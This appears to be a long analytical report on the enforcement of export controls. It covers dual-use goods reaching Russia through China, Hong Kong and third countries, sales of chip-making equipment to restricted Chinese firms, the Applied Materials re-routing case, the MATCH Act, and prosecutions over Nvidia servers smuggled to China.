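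A Chinese export record for a machine tool could reflect either reallocation or re-routing, depending on whether a Chinese or a German company made the tool. Selling even a Chinese-made tool to Russia may break American law under the foreign direct product rule if the factory used American technology. The six-digit code is the same in each case, and the published figures do not identify the maker or the brand owner.

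Goods that reached Russia through a third country did not necessarily come from the West. Turkey had no ban on selling to Russia, yet its exports of dual-use goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan were about $0.5 billion above their earlier average. Chupilkin and colleagues suggest that some sellers in neutral countries preferred to send sensitive goods to Russia indirectly. A Turkish manufacturer might do this to avoid secondary sanctions, even if its product contained nothing from the West.

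## How much still reached Russia, at what price, and in which weapons

Russian customs records of individual shipments identify the manufacturer, unlike published trade statistics. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, has used unofficially circulated copies of these records to measure Russia's imports of the most sensitive goods. Its findings seem to conflict. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, January 2024) put these imports only 10% below their pre-sanctions level. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, April 2026) reported that they had fallen by more than half.

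Both studies cover the goods on the Common High Priority (CHP) list, which has six tiers.

| Tier | Goods | Position of Russia and its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits, such as processors | Russia cannot make them, and few companies elsewhere can |
| 2 | Wireless and satellite-navigation equipment, passive electronic components | Russia may make some, but prefers Western products |
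| 3.A | Discrete electronic components, navigation equipment, digital cameras | More countries can supply them |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components | Russia has found several new suppliers |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing circuit boards | Russia pays well above the world price |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Russia depends heavily on China |

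Civilians also use many of these goods, so the total can rise without the arms industry receiving more. Communications equipment made up 31% of the imports by value in 2023, and the list includes smartphones.

### Two counts of the same trade

Bilousova and colleagues counted $8.77 billion of priority goods entering Russia between January and October 2023. That is $877 million a month, 16% below the average of $1.04 billion a month before the sanctions (January 2021 to February 2022). The published figure of a 10% fall seems to come from a longer period that begins in August 2022, when imports were higher.

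The earlier average is also too high for a fair comparison because Russia was stockpiling. Imports reached $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without that quarter, the average is about $890 million a month, almost the same as in 2023. By this count, the controls cut imports by about 45% between March and July 2022, and then imports recovered.

The leaked customs records became less complete after 2023, so Risinger and colleagues used mirror statistics, which miss different trade than the customs records do. They found that direct exports from the sanctioning countries had almost disappeared and that China supplied about 75% of the remaining trade.

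| Trade | Russian customs records | Trading partners' reports |
|---|---|---|
| From Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and other customs-union members | Incomplete | Kazakhstan's reports stop in February 2024 |
| From the United Arab Emirates | Included | Missing |
| Goods whose seller declares another destination | Included if the Russian importer declares them | Missing |
| Trade since 2024 | Increasingly incomplete | Mostly available, with delays |

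The countries that don't publish figures did not supply enough to explain the difference. The United Arab Emirates, one of them, supplied only about 5% of Russia's priority goods in 2023. Most of the difference must therefore come from countries that publish figures but record too little.

The third edition of the KSE Institute's tracker, *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026), published in October, combines the two sources. It puts the possible gap between recorded and actual trade at $6–7 billion for China and $5–6 billion for Hong Kong, compared with less than $1 billion for the sanctioning countries. With this trade included, Russia's imports may have been at or above their pre-war level in 2023 before declining in 2024. China's share falls to 50–70%, depending on the month.

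The January 2024 report was therefore roughly right about 2023, and the fall of more than half applies only to the trade that Russia's partners declared. A Hong Kong exporter who fears American sanctions has a reason to hide a sale that the Russian importer declares.

The decline in 2024 is less certain. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, found that recorded Russian imports of electronics from China dropped from $1.6 billion to $260 million that year. It suggested that Russia had switched from separate branded components to custom-built assemblies from little-known makers. A chip that arrives soldered to a circuit board may fall under a different customs code, so chip imports would seem to shrink even if Russia received as many chips as before.

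Russia has also begun to hide imports from its customs data. The 2025 data list no shipments in 180 categories of complex goods, mostly electronics and industrial equipment, according to The Insider's *Russia's customs service starts concealing import data on sanctioned goods* (2025). NORDSINT's *Gone fishing* (2026), a joint investigation with The Insider, describes a Chinese company's sale of more than $700,000 of optical fibre and targeting modules for drones to a buyer in Vladivostok. The 2025 customs data, however, show the company only as a minor exporter of non-military goods.

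Russia had less success in replacing the wider range of goods that its industry needs. Bilousova and colleagues also tracked 485 narrower product categories that they considered critical to the arms industry, including vehicle parts. Imports of these were about 30% lower in 2023 than before the sanctions. *Trade sanctions*, a paper from the Bank of Finland, found a 27% fall across all sanctioned products. Russian firms that had relied on those products lost 14% of their output, and firms in the military supply chain suffered similar declines.

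Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found in *Working Around Sanctions* that sellers in countries that had not imposed sanctions fully replaced the lost trade for two-thirds of strategic products, but for only a third of all sanctioned products. Russia seems to have put the most effort and money into getting the goods that Western governments most wanted to stop. If so, the controls hurt Russian industry in general more than they hurt the supply of priority goods.

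### Western makers and Hong Kong sellers

The customs records also help establish how much of the trade consisted of Western products, which published statistics do not show. Companies headquartered in the sanctioning countries made at least 44%, or about $3.9 billion, of the priority goods that reached Russia in the first ten months of 2023. American companies accounted for more than half of that amount. Intel's products were worth $351 million, and those of Analog Devices, another American chipmaker, were worth $269 million.

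Western governments had few chances to inspect these goods. Factories in the sanctioning countries made only 21% of Russia's priority imports, sellers based there handled 10%, and less than 5% was shipped to Russia from those countries. Many Western brands manufacture abroad, often in China. An American processor may be packaged in China, sold by a trader in Hong Kong and shipped to Russia without ever passing through American customs. American controls can still apply under the foreign direct product rule, but officials have to learn of the sale before they can enforce them. Some of the trade was legal because the sanctions had exemptions.

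Hong Kong companies sold 31% of the priority goods, though Hong Kong makes few of them. Its role was largest in processors and other integrated circuits, where it took over Western suppliers' share. The second *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) suggests that most of these chips may still be Western products. Chinese suppliers replaced Western ones almost completely in some simpler products, such as power converters, where China accounted for 95% of reported exports to Russia in 2025.

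The tracker's October edition casts doubt on Risinger and colleagues' conclusion in the first edition that Russia could not easily buy Western products in Hong Kong. Before the war, Russia bought most of its tier 1 chips from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021, and the first edition found that Hong Kong's recorded exports barely made up for the loss of these sales. According to the October edition, Hong Kong's recorded exports of priority goods to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, but the true amount may have roughly doubled. For electronics in tiers 1, 2 and 3.A, individual transactions indicated three to four times as much trade as the official figures. Tier 1 was the only tier in which estimated imports stayed consistently above the pre-war level.

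One set of figures, from Simola (2026), *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, does not fit this result. Simola compared Russian import data with partners' export data for five priority products, including processors, and both sources recorded less trade in 2024 than in 2021. However, processors are only part of tier 1, 2021 was a year of stockpiling, and the Russian data for 2024 are incomplete. Chip imports may well have been higher in 2023 than in a normal pre-war year and still have fallen below their 2021 level in 2024.

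Western exporters could not have detected the Hong Kong trade from their countries' export totals. Even before the war, Russia took a tiny share of the sanctioning countries' exports of priority goods, and Hong Kong buys so many of these goods that diverting enough to supply Russia would hardly change the totals. To find the diversion, officials would need to know whom each Hong Kong distributor sells to.

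### What Russia paid

Dollar totals can also rise while quantities fall. The value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024, but the quantity fell by 13%, so the price per unit doubled.

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a study for the Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT), found that the price of sanctioned Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87% over those years. The KSE trackers contain two other estimates, one several times higher and one much lower.

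| Estimate | Price that Russia pays | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korhonen and Simola | To China for sanctioned goods, change from 2021 to 2024 | Change for China's other customers | Up 87%, against 9% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | To China for priority goods, level in 2025 | Level for China's other customers | About 300% higher |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | To all suppliers for priority goods, level during most of the war | Level for all other buyers from all suppliers | Less than 50% higher |

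Korhonen and Simola describe comparing China's prices to Russia with its prices to other destinations, and The Moscow Times (2025) reports the 9% figure in the same way. *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025), a report in Fortune, instead presents the 9% as the increase that other countries charged Russia, which appears to be a misreading.

The 87% is a price rise over time, so it can't be compared directly with the 300%, which is a premium over what others paid. Russia's price rose by about 72% relative to what China's other customers paid (1.87/1.09). Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Russia was already paying more than those customers in 2021. If it was paying, say, twice as much, a further relative rise of 72% would bring its price to 3.4 times theirs. That is a premium of about 240%, not far from the KSE figure for the following year.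 The match can only be rough, because the two studies cover different goods, and BOFIT's covers machinery and mechanical appliances.

The choice of benchmark explains much of the gap between 300% and 50%. Suppose China sells a bearing to Russia for $40 and to its other customers for $10. Western makers sell theirs for $50, and the world's other buyers are split evenly between the two, so the average world price is $30. Russia pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world average. The overall premium is lower still because Russia's suppliers outside China charged less than the world price for tier 2 goods and only slightly more for tier 3.A goods, the two tiers with the highest value.

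The better benchmark depends on what Russia received for its $40. If it received the ordinary $10 bearing, the mark-up is 300%, but if the bearing was as good as the Western product, Russia paid less than the usual price for that quality. Customs figures don't show which it received, because they give only an average price per unit for everything under a code. The premium in 2021 suggests that Russia was already buying better or more specialised goods than China's other customers, though it may also have bought in small quantities or bargained badly. But Simola cites Russian surveys in which companies often found the substitutes worse than the Western goods they replaced, and a comparison with world prices would miss that loss of quality.

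Korhonen and Simola's method is the most useful for judging the sanctions, because it removes any quality difference that stayed constant between 2021 and 2024. It would still overstate the mark-up if Russia began to buy more advanced Chinese machines once Western ones were unavailable.

Other studies agree that prices rose but differ on the amount. According to Simola, prices of sanctioned goods from China rose 40–60% more than those of other products, and prices from Central Asia rose by up to 100%. Turkish suppliers charged Russia 25–55% more than they charged other customers. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russia's overall import prices rose by 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022. The new suppliers were generally cheaper than the old ones, so switching to more expensive producers cannot explain the increase.

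The extra cost was probably lowest for the goods that matter most in missiles. Chinese exporters charged Russia their smallest premiums in tiers 1 and 2, which contain the chips and communications equipment. The recovery in chip imports is therefore more likely than the rise in bearing imports to reflect a real increase in quantity. The premium was highest for machine tools, in tier 4.B, where it went from modest to nearly 300%. This was the only tier in which Russia's declared imports rose above their earlier level, but at that premium Russia may have received fewer machines for more money.

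### India, Malaysia and the threat to banks

Exports to Russia through some routes surged and then dropped within months. India's exports of tier 3.A goods to Russia, such as electronic components and navigation equipment, were worth between $1 million and $10 million in a typical month of 2023. They rose to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, which made India the second-largest supplier after China. In September they fell to $7 million.

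Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to American pressure on banks. In December 2023, President Biden signed an order authorising secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry. A bank cut off from the American financial system cannot serve most of its international customers, so even a small risk of sanctions outweighs the fees from handling payments for a few electronics shipments. In July 2024, Wally Adeyemo, then deputy secretary of the US Treasury, reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association with a thinly veiled threat to use this power.

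The timing leaves some doubt about the letter's effect, because exports nearly doubled between June and August, after it was sent. Traders may have been delivering goods that customers had already paid for, or hurrying to finish before the banks reacted. India and Russia were also trying to balance their trade, which could have caused a temporary surge. Still, a 95% fall in one month is hard to explain by ordinary changes in demand.

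Malaysia's exports of tier 3.B goods, the group that includes bearings, peaked in the same month as India's, at $20 million. For most of 2025 they were below $1 million a month. Risinger and colleagues do not identify a cause. Part of the trade may have moved to Thailand, whose exports of priority goods to Russia reached a record $32 million in February 2025. Thailand has published no later figures, so it is unclear whether that trade continued. The decline in Malaysia's recorded exports is therefore weak evidence that Russia received fewer bearings.

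Unlike a licence requirement, pressure on banks does not depend on officials knowing where the goods are. A trader can set up a new company in another country within days, but the company still needs a bank, and many payments pass through the United States. Even the Chinese drone-parts supplier in the NORDSINT investigation named Citibank, an American bank, as the intermediary on its invoice. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing export controls learning from and using the financial system*, want banks to monitor trade in controlled goods much as they already look for money laundering.

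Chinese banks were also cautious at times. A source close to the Russian government complained to Reuters that China "sometimes" stopped payments, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*. If the December 2023 order had made trade riskier without stopping it, Chinese sellers should have raised their prices, but Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium. The order may instead have blocked some sales altogether, which would fit the decline in estimated imports in 2024, or the monthly price data may be too erratic to show a modest effect.

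The trackers' price and trade data end in 2025, but China's trade with Russia in all goods grew by more than 20% in the first half of 2026 (BOFIT, 2026). In November, China imposed new controls on exports of components that Russia uses in its Shahed attack drones (The Moscow Times, *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia*, 2026). If China enforces these controls, they could matter more than another Western restriction on a transit country, because China both makes components and is the main route to Russia.

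### Parts recovered from weapons

Ukrainian investigators take apart the missiles, drones and vehicles that Russia leaves on the battlefield and record the foreign parts. By January 2024, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented 2,797 foreign parts. Companies from the sanctioning countries made 95% of the total, including 72% made by American companies. Chinese companies made 4%. The experts who dismantled the weapons saw no clear sign that Russia was replacing advanced Western components with Russian or Chinese ones.

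The Chinese share is not directly comparable with the trade figures, in which Chinese companies made 41% of Russia's priority imports. The trade figures are in dollars and include civilian telephones and network equipment, while the Ukrainian list counts parts. The two also describe different stages of supply. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, estimates that at least 60% of the critical components and production tools for Russia's arms industry come from China, according to Ukrinform's *Russia receives about 60% of critical components for defense industry from China*. An American chip that a Russian buys in Shenzhen counts as American in a list of recovered parts and as Chinese in a list of suppliers.

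Finding such a chip in a Russian weapon does not prove that anyone broke export controls, because Russia bought large stocks before the invasion. Production dates can help show when a component reached Russia. Vlasiuk described a Kh-101 cruise missile, made in October 2025, that contained about 125 American components with various production dates. Any made after February 2022 must have reached Russia while the controls were in force. Older ones could have been in a Russian warehouse since 2021, or in a Hong Kong distributor's until 2025.

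Brand names are less reliable. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet found bearings in Russian drones that carried the name of the Swedish manufacturer SKF and appeared to come from its Chinese factory. SKF said they were counterfeit, according to FREE Network's *Torbjörn Becker on sanctions evasion through third countries* (2025). If so, the bearings are evidence of sales by a Chinese forger, not of leakage from SKF. Even genuine parts can seldom be traced, because a chip passes through several distributors and carries no record of them.

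The number of recovered parts also depends on how hard investigators look. After one attack in October 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence examined the debris of nearly 500 drones and 50 missiles and found tens of thousands of foreign components, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions*. That is many times the 2,797 on the earlier list, but leakage did not necessarily grow by the same factor. To estimate leakage from debris, researchers would need to know how many weapons Russia built, how many parts each contained and what share arrived after the controls began. They would still miss the parts in unfired weapons and in storage.

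By a rough calculation, Russia's missiles require only a small share of this trade. Ukraine's government estimated that Russia was making about 115 missiles a month by the end of 2023, up from about 50 in 2022. If each contained 125 American components, as the Kh-101 did, Russia would have needed about 14,400 components a month. At $100 each, they would have cost $1.4 million a month, less than 0.2% of the value of Russia's monthly imports of priority goods. Even if the controls had stopped nine-tenths of the trade, enough would have been left for every missile, provided that the right components got through.

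## Company and enforcement records on chip-making equipment

Chinese firms on American restriction lists have bought billions of dollars' worth of chip-making equipment a year, mostly by ordering it legally from the makers. Governments should nevertheless find it easier to keep equipment from a barred buyer than to keep chips from one, because a chip factory needs more than a hundred pieces of equipment and regular help from the makers' engineers.

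### Few makers and large machines

Five companies make 80–85% of the world's chip-making equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML has about 83% of the market for lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It sold 418 of them in 2024. By comparison, American companies were on course to install more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. The US House Select Committee on the CCP published these figures in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025), which draws on sales data from all five toolmakers.

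The most advanced lithography machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and chipmakers rely on the manufacturers to maintain them. By the criteria Goodman and colleagues applied to computers in 1995, lithography machines resemble 1980s supercomputers, while AI servers are more like the smaller computers that dealers resold.

### Factories, named firms and exempt allies

The American controls depend partly on how advanced a factory's chips are, which the industry describes by "node", a label in nanometres (nm) that gets smaller as chips improve. The rules count logic chips, such as processors, as advanced at 16/14 nm and below, and set separate thresholds for memory chips. For all of China, they control more than three dozen kinds of equipment that only advanced factories need. The Netherlands has also refused to let ASML sell China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print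 the finest patterns.

Most other equipment works at many nodes. The same etching machine can help make an AI processor or a simple chip for a car, so the rules for this equipment depend on the buyer. An American toolmaker needs a licence to sell the machine to a factory that makes advanced chips or belongs to a firm on the Entity List, but not to sell it to other Chinese factories.

Whether American controls cover equipment made abroad depends partly on which country it comes from. In December 2024 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to cover tools from countries such as South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, but it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had introduced their own controls. The Japanese and Dutch rules resemble the American ones for equipment restricted throughout China but are looser on sales to named firms. For example, Lam needs an American licence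 to supply an etching machine to a listed Chinese chipmaker, while Tokyo Electron usually does not.

### Sales to China and to restricted firms

The five toolmakers' sales to China rose by 66% between 2022 and 2024, from about $23 billion to $38 billion, even as the controls tightened. China's share of their revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. In 2024 that share was 44% at Tokyo Electron and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

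Much of this trade supplied factories making older kinds of chip, which the controls did not target. The committee, which wants much stricter rules, acknowledges that China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown little since the controls began. It cites an American government assessment that Huawei, China's largest chip designer, would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Another estimate was 800,000, with a shortage of advanced memory limiting output after that.

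Sales to restricted firms are closer to a measure of leakage. The committee counts a firm as restricted if it is on any of three American lists or is a known affiliate of a listed firm. Only one of the three, the Entity List, requires export licences. The table shows sales to firms that were already restricted when they bought the equipment. The 2022 figures are derived from the changes the committee reports.

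| Toolmakers | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | About $1.8 billion | $0.79 billion |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | Under $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion |

American sales fell by about $1 billion, while Dutch and Japanese sales rose by at least $2.8 billion. Some of this shift is trade reallocation, which Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino also found in export statistics. However, ASML accounted for $2.98 billion of the 2024 total, and American companies offer no real alternative to its lithography machines. Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with American companies, sold $1.23 billion. The restriction lists also grew over the period, and ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to all Chinese customers more than doubled. The figures therefore show that the American controls failed to reduce restricted firms' total purchases, but they do not show how many orders moved from American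 to foreign makers.

The equipment went straight from the maker to the buyer, so none of this was re-routing. The committee did not look for illegal sales and does not allege any. As with the Toshiba milling machines of the 1980s, an American licence requirement for exports to Japan would have made no difference, because the goods were Japanese.

The US government licensed some American sales to restricted firms. BIS put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List in December 2020, but adopted a presumption of denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Between January 2021 and late 2024, two toolmakers filed 262 applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 149 (57%), denied 27 (10%), and either returned the rest without a decision or had not yet decided them. The licence requirement achieved little here because the review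 policy allowed most of the trade.

### Buyers that were not yet on a list

American toolmakers also sold far more to firms that the government restricted later than to firms it had already restricted. Two of them got 20% of their 2024 worldwide revenue from companies that were restricted by February 2025, but only 2% from companies already restricted at the time.

Lam's sales to restricted firms fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Its sales to firms that the US government had not yet restricted but soon would rose from about $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion, as calculated from percentages given by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee suggests that these new customers were taking over the role of the old ones. They may also have been buying heavily to equip new factories, as any new chipmaker must.

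Several of these firms had ties to Huawei. SwaySure and Pengxinxu (PST), two chipmakers that BIS listed in December 2024, belong to an investment company of the Shenzhen city government. The same company owns Pengxinwei (PXW), which BIS had listed two years earlier.

BIS tried to speed up this process with its affiliates rule of September 2025, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed firms. The rule would have stopped a listed chipmaker from buying through a new subsidiary. It would not have extended PXW's restrictions to its sister companies, SwaySure and PST, because PXW does not own them. The rule would reach them only if BIS listed their parent.

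The rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that a year's suspension would spare exporters 245 licence applications. That number is small, but it excludes sales that companies would have dropped rather than apply for a licence.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, so the Entity List rules still do not apply to an unlisted subsidiary. On 9 November China also announced that it would extend its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links this decision to trade talks with the United States. The matching dates suggest that both governments are using these controls as leverage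 in negotiations.

### Buying ahead and moving machines between factories

The share of ASML's machines that went to China doubled in two years. Most of the machines that went there were deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older technology than extreme ultraviolet (EUV). "Immersion" DUV machines print finer patterns than "dry" ones by placing water between the lens and the wafer.

| Share of ASML's unit sales that went to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
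|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion machines | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

American lawmakers regard this as stockpiling ahead of new rules. The pattern is consistent with this, since immersion machines were the next likely target and the Dutch government restricted the three best models in late 2023. But China's share of dry machines, which faced no comparable restriction, also rose, by 28 percentage points compared with 44 for immersion machines. So Chinese factories were also expanding for other reasons, or customers elsewhere were ordering less. Fear of new controls may explain only the difference between the two increases, though worried buyers may have stocked up on dry machines as well.

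After the Dutch restriction, Chinese orders for two of the three models fell to zero, while orders for a weaker immersion model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. The 1980i suits 28 nm production but can also make 7 nm chips, though more slowly and with more waste. The United States required a licence to send it to certain advanced factories but not elsewhere in China.

A buyer could therefore order the machine for a permitted factory and use it in a barred one. SMIC's factories make chips from 350 nm down to 7 nm, so a company like it has uses for the same machine on both sides of the threshold. Moving the machine between factories inside China would not show up in trade statistics. The committee warns that Chinese firms could be doing this but doesn't say how many machines have been diverted. Toolmakers are better placed to find out because their engineers visit the factories.

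### Applied Materials and the route through South Korea

The best-documented case of re-routing involves Applied Materials and ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied built most of each implanter in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and had usually shipped such equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without needing a licence. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes what happened once those shipments required one.

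In spring 2020 Applied began planning a "dual-build" process in case SMIC came under restrictions. On 25 September BIS told the company that it now needed a licence to supply SMIC with this equipment. The next day a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. Workers in Gloucester partly built the machines to SMIC's orders, then sent them to a Korean subsidiary with nearly all the remaining parts. Workers there finished and tested most of the modules, but only stored one type, unchanged, before shipping the equipment to China.

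Applied's trade compliance staff thought that the Korean work made the machines foreign products. They relied on a "substantial transformation" test, which they applied mainly by counting hours of labour. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations. When Applied's software blocked a shipment to SMIC, employees could override the block if the machine passed their checklist.

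The company had also applied for licences, but it feared losing SMIC as a customer while it waited. A manager wrote in January 2021 that competitors were "knocking on their door". Applied expected to lose $112–150 million a year in implanter revenue, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. SMIC's managers said a shortage of implanters was delaying the expansion of a Beijing factory.

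BIS counted 54 illegal re-exports and two attempts between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million in total. Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice that value. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that this was the legal maximum, and that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own inquiries without action. Applied must also audit its compliance twice, and BIS can bar it from exporting for three years if it does not pay or complete the audits. For a company with about 90% of its revenue abroad, the threat of an export ban is much more serious than the fine, which equals roughly two years of the implanter sales it was trying to keep.

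The case follows the same pattern as the Malaysian server example, with an allied country as the intermediate stop, but here the maker arranged every step itself and knew the final buyer. A licence requirement for shipments to South Korea might have helped. Applied would have had to explain why it was sending half-finished machines there, and officials could have corrected its legal error before the first one left. But many licensing systems exempt trusted companies' transfers to their own subsidiaries in allied countries, and this shipment would have looked like such a transfer.

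The amounts that investigators have documented differ greatly between routes.

| Route to a restricted or soon-to-be-restricted Chinese firm | Documented value | Through a third country? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML and Tokyo Electron sell to restricted firms | $4.2 billion in 2024 | No | No violation alleged |
| Lam sells to firms restricted later | About $3.3 billion in 2024 | No | No violation alleged |
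| A chipmaker moves equipment from a permitted to a barred factory | Unknown | No | Illegal without a licence if American rules cover the equipment |
| Applied ships implanters through its Korean subsidiary | $126 million in 2020–22, including attempts | Yes, South Korea | Illegal |

Enforcement records contain only the cases officials detect, so there may be more re-routing than they show. But billions of dollars' worth of re-routed machines would be hard to hide from the few companies that install and service them. Chinese firms could also buy enough equipment lawfully that they had little reason to try.

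### Installed machines, servicing and components

A ban on new sales does not remove equipment already in place. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied for about $1.4 billion, and many still work. Any later control must account for these machines and everything Chinese factories have bought since.

Restricting servicing gives governments some influence over machines already sold. Under a sales ban alone, a hypothetical factory with 100 machines would keep them all. If the makers also stopped servicing them and 15% of the working machines failed each year, 61 would be left after three years. The factory could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines, training its own engineers or buying spares from dealers. No public estimate establishes how fast real machines would fail.

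American citizens and companies already need a licence to service equipment in restricted factories that make advanced chips. No ally has an equally broad rule. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing and applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn (another chipmaker in the group listed in December 2024) and ASML's own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had not approved any of the applications that the committee reviewed, but ASML can usually ship parts from the Netherlands without BIS's permission.

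A complete ban on servicing would remove a source of information for enforcement, because the toolmakers' engineers can see where a machine is and what it produces. The committee wants toolmakers to inspect factories regularly, which would be difficult if their staff could not enter. The committee would allow licences for servicing in narrow cases where the work protects the integrity of the equipment.

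Limits on components would affect the machines China builds for itself. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. ASML gets all its critical optics from one German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, and Chinese toolmakers lack optics of that quality. But other components are smaller and more widely sold than a lithography machine, so a ban on them would be easier to evade through the kind of re-routing that undermines controls on chips.

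### The MATCH Act and the arguments over it

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill before Congress, would give allies a deadline to match American controls on key equipment, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. On 8 December 2026 congressional leaders added it to the annual defence bill. The new deadline is 150 days, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). Servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories would require a licence, foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years.

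An earlier version, Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require licences, with a presumption of denial, for key equipment going anywhere in China except to existing foreign-owned factories. American jurisdiction could extend to foreign machines with any controlled American content, or with chips made using American technology, which almost every complex machine contains.

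That version allowed 240 days and acknowledged that buyers might stockpile during any extension. At the 2024 rate of $38 billion a year, Chinese factories would spend about $16 billion in 150 days and $25 billion in 240, though the bill would cover only part of these purchases. The shorter deadline would therefore leave time for fewer purchases, and the difference would be larger if buyers rushed to stockpile.

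ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the bill could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. It has also argued that a ban would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to the Chinese news report *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (快科技, 2026). The same report puts China's share of ASML's sales this year at about 20%. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary (ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026). Beijing says the American curbs threaten global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

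Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. That supports ASML's argument, but by 2015, well before the broad controls, China had already set out to replace foreign equipment. The committee replies that China is already investing as much as its toolmakers can absorb. It adds that controls on a few types of equipment let Chinese firms replace foreign suppliers one machine at a time, while a broad ban would force them to replace everything at once. Neither side can show how fast Chinese toolmakers would have grown under different rules.

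The commercial cost is also disputed. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill could threaten €5–7 billion of ASML's sales in China, but expected the company to redirect most of those sales to other customers. Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, had similarly said of excluding China that "the fabs would be built somewhere else." If so, the toolmakers would lose less than their sales to China suggest. American toolmakers have more to fear from controls that don't apply to their foreign competitors, which was the worry of Applied's managers when they turned to South Korea.

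## Criminal cases on smuggled AI chips

An AI server is much easier to re-route than a lithography machine because it fits on a pallet, many dealers trade it, and it runs for years without a visit from the maker's engineers. Since late 2025, American prosecutors have announced at least five cases over Nvidia chips bound for China, and prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases. Most of the alleged schemes involved shipping through a country to which exports needed no American licence and lying about who the buyer was.

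### The Super Micro servers

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers held Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, according to Fortune (2026).

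The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought, and prosecutors have not accounted for all of it. Their most specific figure is at least $510 million of servers sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The timing may reflect rules requiring a licence for chips sent to most countries, which were due to apply from 15 May 2025 until BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce them. The department does not connect the shipments to the rules in its release, but a buyer who expected the Southeast Asian route to close had good reason to hurry.

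Liaw and Chang allegedly helped to prepare false records that named the Southeast Asian company as the end user, to get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff. When those staff inspected the servers in August 2025, they found rows of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of machines that had already gone to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the staff recorded 2,107 servers and that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer.

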